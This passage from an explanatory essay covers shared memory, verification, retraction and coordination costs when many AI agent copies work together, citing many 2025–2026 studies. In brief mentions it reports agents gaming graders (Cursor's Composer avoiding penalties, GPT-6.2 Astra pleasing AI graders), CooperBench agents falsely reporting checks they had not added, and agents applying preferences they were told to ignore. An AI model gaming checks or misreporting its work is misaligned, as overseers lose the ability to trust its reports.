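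People don't necessarily write the best skills. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that starts from a generic skill and improves it automatically for each task. On SkillsBench, agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the resulting skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills that agents wrote without this process. But skills made for one task may be less useful on others, and a shared library needs procedures that work for many tasks.

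### When another system's experience helps

Sharing helps an instance most when it lacks relevant experience of its own. Hu and colleagues tested this with ShareMem, a system in which agents working for different people pool their procedures but keep each person's preferences separate. They divided recordings of people using websites among 20 simulated users, then tested each user's agent on new web tasks.

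When an agent had no earlier experience of a website, sharing raised its success on individual steps by 4.1 points. When it had experience of about half the websites, the gain was 1.3 points. When it had experience of nearly all of them, sharing lowered the score by 0.13 points, effectively no change. A million copies doing similar work would have much the same experience, so most of what they shared would be redundant.

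The quality of the experience matters just as much. In the main test, the pooled procedures came from correct human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, the score fell by 5.9 points with sharing and 1.5 points without it. The 4.4-point difference is as large as the whole benefit of sharing.

Systems that work differently can also learn from each other. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCon*, tested a shared memory for questions about documents, charts, diagrams and maps. It stores lessons from individual questions and groups related ones under general rules. They used two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek Harness, both running the same model. One harness built a memory from 1,000 questions, and the other then used and extended it on 1,000 different ones. With the extended memory, the first harness's average over 11 benchmarks rose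 from 53.5 to 55.7 when Codex went first, and from 53.4 to 56.6 when DeepSeek Harness did.

Most of Codex's gain came from one benchmark of multi-page documents, where its score rose from 66.1 to 80.3. But Codex had scored 79.5 there with no memory, so the extended memory mainly repaired harm done by the original. On the other ten benchmarks, the average gain was about 0.9 points. The extended memory also drew on twice as many questions, and Zeng and colleagues didn't test how Codex would have done if it had added the second thousand questions itself. The experiment therefore shows that a system can use another's contributions, but not that an outsider's experience is better than more of its own.

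Each system's contributions seem to have reflected its strengths. Codex was better than DeepSeek Harness on ParseBench, a benchmark for extracting information from documents. DeepSeek Harness's ParseBench score rose from 52.3 to 65.9 after Codex extended its memory, while Codex's score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek Harness extended Codex's memory. Evidently, a weaker system's lessons can displace or dilute a stronger system's good ones.

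A capable model may be harder to help with memory. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 301 questions from GAIA, a test that requires multi-step reasoning and tool use. It answered 48.2% correctly without memory. It did worse with each of five existing memory systems, scoring between 41.9% and 47.5%. With XferAgent, which combines an agent's own experience with that of other agents, it scored 52.2%, or 12 more correct answers than without memory.

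XferAgent tracks how well tasks went when an agent was given each memory. When Li, Bai and colleagues stopped using these results to rank memories, accuracy fell to 48.2%, the same as without memory. Choosing memories that closely matched the wording of the task was apparently not enough to improve accuracy.

Small differences in these results may be noise. In a separate test on 45 tasks, Li, Bai and colleagues changed two settings that turned out not to affect which memories the agent received. Accuracy still moved by as much as 11 points, presumably by chance.

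Experience is most likely to mislead when it mixes a general method with details that are true only where it was gained. In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a kettle. Filling it and then heating it works in any kitchen, but the kettle's location is useful only in one. Their system shares the procedure and keeps the location in the memory of the agent that works in that kitchen.

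Labelling such details may not stop agents from misapplying them. In one version of ShareMem, agents could also see other users' preferences, labelled by user, and were told not to apply them, but some did anyway. On the coding test, Gemma 4-26B scored 50.1 in this version and 57.6 when it could see only its own user's preferences.

A detail can also go out of date. In *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that obsolete knowledge often fails without any obvious sign because it still looks relevant. For example, a note about last year's version of a program still matches a search for that program. Unless the note records when and where it worked, an instance may follow it perfectly and get the wrong result.

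## How is shared knowledge checked before it spreads?

Some notes become outdated, but others are wrong from the start, perhaps because the instance that wrote them misread a log or trusted one lucky run. When people pass on knowledge, they forget some of these errors, along with much that is true. Exact copying keeps everything, so a wrong note can reach every instance and stay in use until someone finds the error. Better copying therefore increases the value of verification, which means establishing that a piece of knowledge is correct before others rely on it.

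### How good does a checker have to be?

Suppose a fraction *e* of the contributions to a shared store is false. A checker accepts a fraction *h* of the true ones (its hit rate) and a fraction *p* of the false ones (its false-pass rate). The share of false items in the store is then:

*s* = *ep* / [*ep* + (1 − *e*)*h*]

If instances submit 1,000 items a day and 200 are false, a checker with *h* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1 accepts 720 true items and 20 false ones, so 2.7% of the stored items are false.

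| False contributions, *e* | Hit rate, *h* | False-pass rate, *p* | False share of the store, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no checker | no checker | 20% |
| 20% | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The checker cuts the ratio of false to true items by a factor of *h*/*p*, which is 9 in the example. Accepting every true item instead of 90% of them would raise that factor only to 10, but cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 90. However, a stricter checker also rejects more true items, and one that accepted only half of them would discard 400 a day.

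The last row of the table is the closest to research, where most new ideas fail. In that row, half the entries in the store are wrong even though the checker looks quite good.

Errors also compound when work builds on earlier work. If 2.7% of the items in the store are false, a project that relies on 20 items picked at random has a 58% chance of using only true ones. If 20% are false, the chance is about 1%.

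Some AI checkers do much worse than the one in the example. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. If a fifth of all submissions were unsound, 19% of the accepted ones would be unsound with the standard prompt and 13% with the stricter one.

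### POLIS: sharing with and without a check

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, measured what checking adds when several models learn from one another. The system, called POLIS, used four small models from different developers, with 1 to 4 billion weights. It repeats five steps:

1. A generator writes problems close to the limit of what the models can solve, and adjusts the difficulty to their success rate.
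2. Each model works out solutions by itself.
3. All the other models check each solution, and POLIS discards it if even one of them rejects it.
4. The models rank the surviving solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
5. Once 1,024 accepted solutions have accumulated, every model trains on them with LoRA.

Zhuang then removed one part at a time. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

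| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without adjusting the difficulty | 53.6% |
| Without the safeguard against drifting from outside problems | 53.3% |
| Without the random problem generator | 52.8% |
| Without shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking by quality | 47.8% |
| Without weight updates | 45.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Before this training, the four models scored 31.6%, 37.0%, 45.5% and 51.8%, an average of about 41.5%. Sharing without peer checking lowered that average by 3.7 points, presumably because the models trained on one another's mistakes. The best method Zhuang tested for learning alone did better, averaging 50.4%.

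Requiring all the peers to agree makes the check strict. If three peers each accept 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept 73% of the correct solutions but only 2.7% of the wrong ones. Losing a quarter of the correct solutions hardly matters in POLIS, because the generator can always write more problems, but the loss would be serious if the rejected item were a rare discovery that only one instance understood.

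The number of checks also grows quickly. If every model checks every other model's solution, four models make 12 checks per problem and a hundred make 9,900. A large population would have to give each item to only a few checkers, so Zhuang treats the choice of who checks what as an important design question.

The models were very small, and Zhuang chose mathematics because the tests all have definite right answers. The tables don't include margins of error. The 17-point loss without peer checking is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show how much a population of leading models would lose, since they would submit fewer wrong answers. It also doesn't show that peers could check work without definite right answers, such as a business plan.

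### Proofs a computer can check

POLIS relies on the fact that recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer in turn. The last model sees all the earlier attempts, so it may be able to pick out the best one even if it would struggle to solve the problem itself. Its answer becomes the standard for training the whole group. The group has no other standard, so a mistake that every member makes would count as correct.

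Formal proof avoids this problem. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematics. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the writer puts *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n* and derives *a* + *b* = 2(*m* + *n*). A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions, or theorems it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

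The kernel's false-pass rate is close to zero, so the share of wrong contributions hardly matters. A thousand instances could each submit a thousand attempts, nearly all wrong, and the store would still hold only valid proofs. The receiver can also rerun the kernel, so it doesn't have to trust the sender or follow the argument. This works even for proofs too long for anyone to read comfortably, such as OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

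The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing a natural number by zero also gives 0. A theorem that includes such an operation can be valid and still differ from the one in a textbook. Somebody has to read the final statement and its definitions and make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

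Most useful knowledge has no formal statement. Programmers can run tests, which is nearly as easy as checking a formal statement, but a test only shows that the program worked in the cases someone thought to try. AI researchers can use benchmarks similarly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built agents that each try to correct one safety failure in another model. An agent proposes a method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and checks whether its benchmark scores improve. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works, whereas fallible human judges might miss an automated researcher's errors. A benchmark covers only what its makers chose to measure, so someone still has to confirm that the fix works in other situations and hasn't damaged the model's general abilities.

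### When people have to read the work

In software development, a programmer usually submits a proposed change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

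The company achieved its doubling after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
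| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that drew a written human comment rose by only about two-thirds. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

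So far the company seems to have avoided measurable harm. Pull requests that undo earlier changes fell slightly as a share of the total, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught most of what people would have caught, or many of the human reviews may never have caught much. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. AI-written pull requests also spent about 20% longer in human review than comparable ones, which is consistent with a shortage of reviewers' time. These findings come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so results may differ elsewhere.

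Reviewers of scientific papers also have too much to read. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, observes that a polished manuscript used to be a sign of months of effort, and reviewers took clear prose as a rough guide to clear thinking. Now one author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos recommends that reviewers mostly disregard the writing, and expects AI systems to eventually both write and review the papers. Notes in a shared memory pose the same problem, since an instance can write up a wrong conclusion as fluently as a right one.

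### Can AI do the checking?

AI reviewers already find real faults in papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) cites trials at the STOC and ICML conferences in which a Google tool gave authors feedback. Among authors with theoretical papers, 35.4% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. In a survey after another trial, at the AI conference AAAI, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4% thought the AI review had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

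In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They found that 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct. However, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore gives almost as much variety as adding another person, but a second and third AI reviewer add less. These figures don't measure how often reviewers overlook the same problems, but copies of one model may well have blind spots in common.

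Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is harder still, because there is no finished result to inspect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion that one proposal was better, by at least two points on a five-point scale.

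People find this hard too. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion and confidence raised that to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap helped raise it to an estimated 77% on the final pairs. Experts spent about 90 hours in total rating and discussing the proposals to produce 92 judgments, and other experts would still dispute about a quarter of them. By contrast, Lean can check a short proof in seconds, with no dispute about the result.

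The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the others scored as low as 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so almost none of the models was clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that neatly answered the question in the prompt, although the instructions told them not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, so better instructions might close part of the gap.

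General ability doesn't guarantee good judgment of this kind. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right, but that is unlikely to explain scores that change when the order of the proposals is swapped.

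Models do much better when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems from AI research. A model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computation, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert's attempt. The estimate of its advantage is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. Unlike TASTE, *TasteVal* supplies the problem, so the model doesn't have to judge which problems matter, and it can correct its wrong guesses after each experiment.

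AI checkers can therefore remove most of the limit on checking where work can be tested against something outside the models, such as a proof kernel, a good set of tests or a quick experiment. Elsewhere they allow more checking with less effort, but they are likely to share some weaknesses with the work they check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model whose own work doesn't meet a standard may also fail to notice when a copy's work doesn't meet it.

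Contributors can also learn what a checker will pass. Cursor's Composer found ways to avoid penalties without doing better work, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. The false-pass rate in the formula rises as contributors adapt, so an operator needs to keep testing the checker on new items already known to be true or false.

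### Withdrawing a wrong fact

Every practical checker lets some errors through, so a shared memory also needs a way to retract them. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese technology company Tencent released in a test version in August 2026. Agents working for the same team can share chat histories, skills, documents and maps of a codebase. New material stays private until someone chooses to share it, and skills go through a review first. The system records who owns each item and which version is current.

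Tencent's documentation doesn't describe how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or what happens when two agents' memories contradict each other. Users raised both problems within hours of the launch. Kerner notes that a wrong fact in a shared memory affects everyone whose agents inherit it, rather than just one person who has to keep correcting their own agent.

With perfect copying, only deletion holds down the number of false items in the store. In the earlier example, at 20 false items a day, the store would contain 7,300 after a year if nobody removed any. If each false item had a 1% chance per day of being found and deleted, the number would level off at about 2,000, and the false share of the store at the end of the year would be about 0.7% instead of 2.7%.

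Exact copies make a wrong entry easier to correct than a false belief held by a million people, because an operator can search for the entry and replace it everywhere at once. Correcting what instances have already done with the entry is harder. One may have rewritten it in a summary, another may have based a skill on it, and a third may have changed a program because of it. To trace these effects, the store has to record which instances read each item and which later items depend on it. The operator can then recheck the dependent items.

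Errors are hardest to correct once models have trained on them, as models in POLIS do after every 1,024 solutions. Deleting the entry from the shared memory doesn't undo its effect on the weights. The operator can restore an earlier set of weights and repeat all the training since then without the false entry. Alternatively, the operator can train the model on the correction and then test whether it still makes the mistake, including when the question is reworded.

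## What does it cost to combine the work of many copies?

Two pieces of work can each pass every check and still fail when combined. Suppose one developer asks an agent to make a program's sorting ignore capitalization, while another asks a second agent to let it sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line of code, and each version works, but the program can use only one, so it loses the other feature. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, along with one in which the edits don't overlap. One agent writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects it to return a dictionary. The edits combine without warning, and then the program fails.

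Checking each contribution separately can't prevent such failures. Integration, the work of making correct contributions fit together, takes additional effort, starting with dividing the task. Agents then use tokens to write and read messages, and some wait for others to finish. If two agents make conflicting edits or do the same job, someone has to redo part of the work. Even searching software for security flaws, which is easy to divide, requires some integration. When Anthropic had a team of agents do this, a separate arbiter agent had to decide whether each flaw was valid and new.

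### How many conversations?

Each of *n* workers can talk to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying these counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Four workers form 6 pairs, 16 form 120, and a million form about 500 billion. Fred Brooks made this calculation famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which explains why adding programmers to a late project can make it later.

A hierarchy needs far fewer links than a team in which every member is linked to every other. A team of 16 with one coordinator directing the other 15 members has 15 links. With ten subordinates for each coordinator, a million workers need six layers of coordinators above them. But a message between workers in distant branches then passes through 11 coordinators, and any of them may lose information when summarising it.

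A shared repository, a common store of files that every worker can read and change, also needs only one link per worker, but it doesn't reduce the amount of reading. If a thousand workers each make one change and everyone has to read everyone else's, that is still 999,000 readings in total. Dividing the work so that most changes don't matter to most workers reduces this number. A shared workspace also can't ensure that agents have the same intentions. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes agents whose files stayed identical while their intentions differed, and finds that several agents working without coordination did worse than one.

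In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), each agent messaged only roughly two to five others, and in one experiment messaging stopped growing between 8 and 16 agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising beyond that, so a team of eight didn't necessarily use the fewest tokens to produce a finished application.

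### When does dividing a task pay?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools and total token budget. The table shows the range of results across the four kinds of team, as a percentage of the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team |
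|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents. One could read the news, another could read company filings and a third could assess operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide naturally, and a single agent did it in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team that split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only one.

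The way a team was organised affected its costs more than its average success:

| Organisation | Average success | Turns of reasoning per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents, results simply joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| A coordinator directing the others | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| A coordinator, plus messages between the others | 45.2% | 44.3 |

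Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns a team of *n* agents takes grows roughly as *n*^1.72, so doubling the team would multiply its turns by about 3.3. The estimate comes from averages over very different kinds of team, and applying it to large teams is an extrapolation. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, the best team size depended on the model and on how the team was organised.

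Teams of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, fewer tasks will be worth dividing among agents as models improve. But the models in the main experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and each attempt used only about 4,800 tokens, which left little room for both messages and work.

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on much longer tasks. An agent had to rebuild a whole program from its documentation and a working copy that it could run but not read. In the team version, the main agent could start up to 20 subagents, which are separate instances with their own contexts. The table shows average results on 30 randomly chosen programs. The score is the share of hidden tests passed, and the costs use the same prices for all three models.

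| Model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Using subagents raised scores slightly, at about three times the cost. One program accounted for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain, and repeated runs of the same setup on the same program typically differed by about 7 points.

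Subagents did save time on a second benchmark, where agents wrote Python libraries from a specification. They cut the average GPT-5.6 Sol run from 27 minutes to 19, because the hidden tests checked each module separately and modules written in parallel could pass early. When agents rebuilt a whole program, no tests could pass until one of them had written the file connecting the modules. Teams typically had that file after 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for a single agent, and they finished no sooner.

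Much of the benefit of subagents seems to have come from extra checking. On 16 hard programs, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points. Adding one sentence that told a single agent to explore the working copy before writing any code raised it by 6.7 points, at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol already worked longer before stopping, and subagents raised its score by only 2.8 points.

Lyu and colleagues also had agents work on three hard programs until a long time limit ran out. At equal cost, the team ended clearly ahead on one, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. A single agent's progress often slowed as its conversation grew, and clearing its context restored its progress faster than continuing the same session.

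### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of work that is hardest to divide. Two agents each had to add one feature to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the 652 tasks, about half the rate of one agent assigned both features.

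On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added its own feature, as in the main test, part of that fall is because more features had to work together.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. They were better at agreeing on where each would edit than on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines between them correctly but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and found that the most common cause, at 42%, was an agent ignoring work its partner had announced. Another 32% came from broken promises, such as an agent reporting that it had added a check that wasn't in the merged program.

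Newer models and better organisation have narrowed the gap. CooperBench (2026) reports that in a May 2026 run of the full benchmark with GPT-5.5, the success rate was 56% for one agent, 51% for two equals sharing a repository, and 61% for a team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad. The team was slower than one agent because the lead typically needed another two minutes to combine the two features after its partner had finished. Among the pairs of equals, 32% ended up with identical code, often because both agents had settled on one feature and lost the other. In a smaller comparison by CooperBench (2026), the team beat one agent by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

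Performance also depends on what the agents share. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs that could only exchange messages succeeded on 13 of 50 tasks, pairs that also shared a repository succeeded on 28, and a single agent succeeded on 24.

In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents turned recurring problems into rules that software then enforced, such as requiring a review before a change to a shared interface goes in. On 47 *CooperBench* tasks, two agents with Relic succeeded on 28, a single agent succeeded on 26, and two agents without Relic did worse than the single agent. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks as broken, so scores on the full set may understate what agents can do.

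Their own software projects show how much a team's organisation can affect its cost. An eight-member team fully met 16.0% of the groups of requirements, about twice as many as one agent, but used 13 times as many tokens. In another version, a scoring formula chose each member's next action, which saved a model call each time. That team met 14.1% with less than a tenth of the first team's tokens. Adding the learned rules raised this to 19.8%, at 1.7 times the cost.

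### Taking turns

Agents can avoid many conflicts by working one after another. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tried this with GPT-5.5 on 14 pairs of closely linked features. Agents working in parallel completed two or three pairs, depending on the method. Agents taking turns completed five, or eight when the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing. On another 14 pairs, where the second agent hadn't been breaking the first one's work, the test didn't help.

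Mediratta and colleagues made a larger comparison. In their contradictory tasks, two requests require conflicting changes to the same code, but a solution exists that satisfies both. In their complementary tasks, the two agents have to agree on an interface. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks, with token use relative to one agent in brackets.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
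|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) |
| Two agents in turn | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) |
| Two in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) |
| Two in parallel, with messages | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) |
| Two in parallel, with messages and each other's request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) |

In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two passed them all. When agents were given those tests to work with, a single agent succeeded on 98% of contradictory tasks, but two unaware agents succeeded on only 38%. Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed much the same pattern.

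Much of the loss seems to occur because neither agent knows what the other has to achieve, since success rose sharply when each could read both requests. A company that controls both agents can supply that information, or give both requests to one agent. Sharing the information is harder when thousands of people direct their own agents in the same codebase.

Taking turns uses few tokens but is slow. If each job takes an hour, a hundred agents working in turn need a hundred hours. Later agents can also undo earlier work. Showing them the edit history raised the share of handovers in which they overwrote their predecessor's work from 15% to 30%. Some agents apparently treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task.

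### Sixteen agents build a compiler

In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 agents the much bigger job of writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). The goal was to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

There was no coordinator, and the agents had no way to message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and followed the same routine:

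1. The agent claimed a task by adding a text file, named after the task, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the later one to pick another.
2. It did the work, then fetched the other agents' changes and resolved any conflicts, which were frequent.
3. It sent its changes to the shared repository and deleted the text file.
4. A new session started with an empty context and read the notes that earlier sessions had left.

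Over two weeks, the agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.6, ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced 140 million tokens, which cost just under $20,000. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The code it generated was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

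At first, the work was easy to divide because hundreds of separate tests were failing and each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. But the Linux kernel was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. The text files couldn't prevent this because the agents hadn't identified separate tasks to claim.

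Carlini's remedy was to let GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler only the rest. If the kernel then worked, the fault lay outside the new compiler's share. If it failed, the agent could hand more files to GCC to narrow the search. Suppose ten files each expose a different bug and each agent tries a random tenth of all the files. The chance that an agent's share contains exactly one of the ten is:

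10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

Different agents therefore mostly found different bugs to fix. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

This remedy needed a compiler that already worked, and a team building something truly new would have no equivalent. Integration also took an agent whose whole job was to combine duplicate code that others had written. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini had to add automatic tests to block such changes. The project shows that 16 agents can build something this large, but Carlini doesn't report how a single agent would have done with the same budget, so we can't tell how much time or money the parallel work saved.

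### More code than finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for gains outside the laboratory in data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete code as a person types raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the extra commits produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

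Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, meaning steps that still depend on people and hold up the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for human work. In a standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights chosen here for illustration, output *Y* depends on AI effort *A* and human effort *H* as follows:

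*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* and *H* both start at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output rises by only 24%. However large *A* becomes, output can't rise by more than 26% unless *H* rises too.

The comparison with similar developers helps separate the effect of AI from general growth in programming, although early adopters may differ in ways the data don't record. The drop from commits to releases is harder to explain. Developers may lack time to review, test or combine the new code. Agents may save their work in smaller pieces, so that 180% more commits contain less than 180% more work. A release can also contain more improvements than before and still count as one. The totals alone aren't enough to separate these explanations or to show how much of the drop comes from integration.

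Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Easier integration might bring more apps to market, but it wouldn't give people more time to use them.

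## Do identical copies find fewer new ideas and share the same faults?

Merging, checking and integration help only if the copies have found different things. Exact sharing makes that less likely, because everyone can switch to the best solution so far and stop looking for others, as the MATLAB contestants tended to do. Identical copies of a model are also likely to start with the same idea and overlook the same faults, even if they never share anything.

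### Sharing and exploring

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated networks of agents working on the same problem. An agent copies a more successful neighbour if it has one, and otherwise tries changes to its own solution. On complex problems, networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first than poorly connected ones, but worse in the long run.

A complex problem is like a landscape with many peaks, where height represents the quality of a solution. An agent that only takes steps uphill ends on a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. Suppose a tenth of all starting points lead uphill to the highest peak. If 20 agents start in random places and climb separately, the chance that at least one gets there is:

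1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Now suppose they all move at once to whichever starting point is currently highest, and that its height doesn't predict where it leads. The chance falls to 10%. It is also 10% for 20 identical agents that start in the same place and climb the same way, even if they never communicate.

### Two paths to a remedy

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this trade-off on 144 students, who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Of the 56 possible mixtures of the starting ingredients, one unlocked a new ingredient called A1 and another unlocked B1. The best mixture using A1 unlocked A2, which led to A3, and the B ingredients worked the same way. Players could then go further only by mixing A3 and B3 together.

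In half of the 24 groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every turn. In the other half, players worked in pairs for the first 36 turns, and then individual players made short visits to other pairs.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
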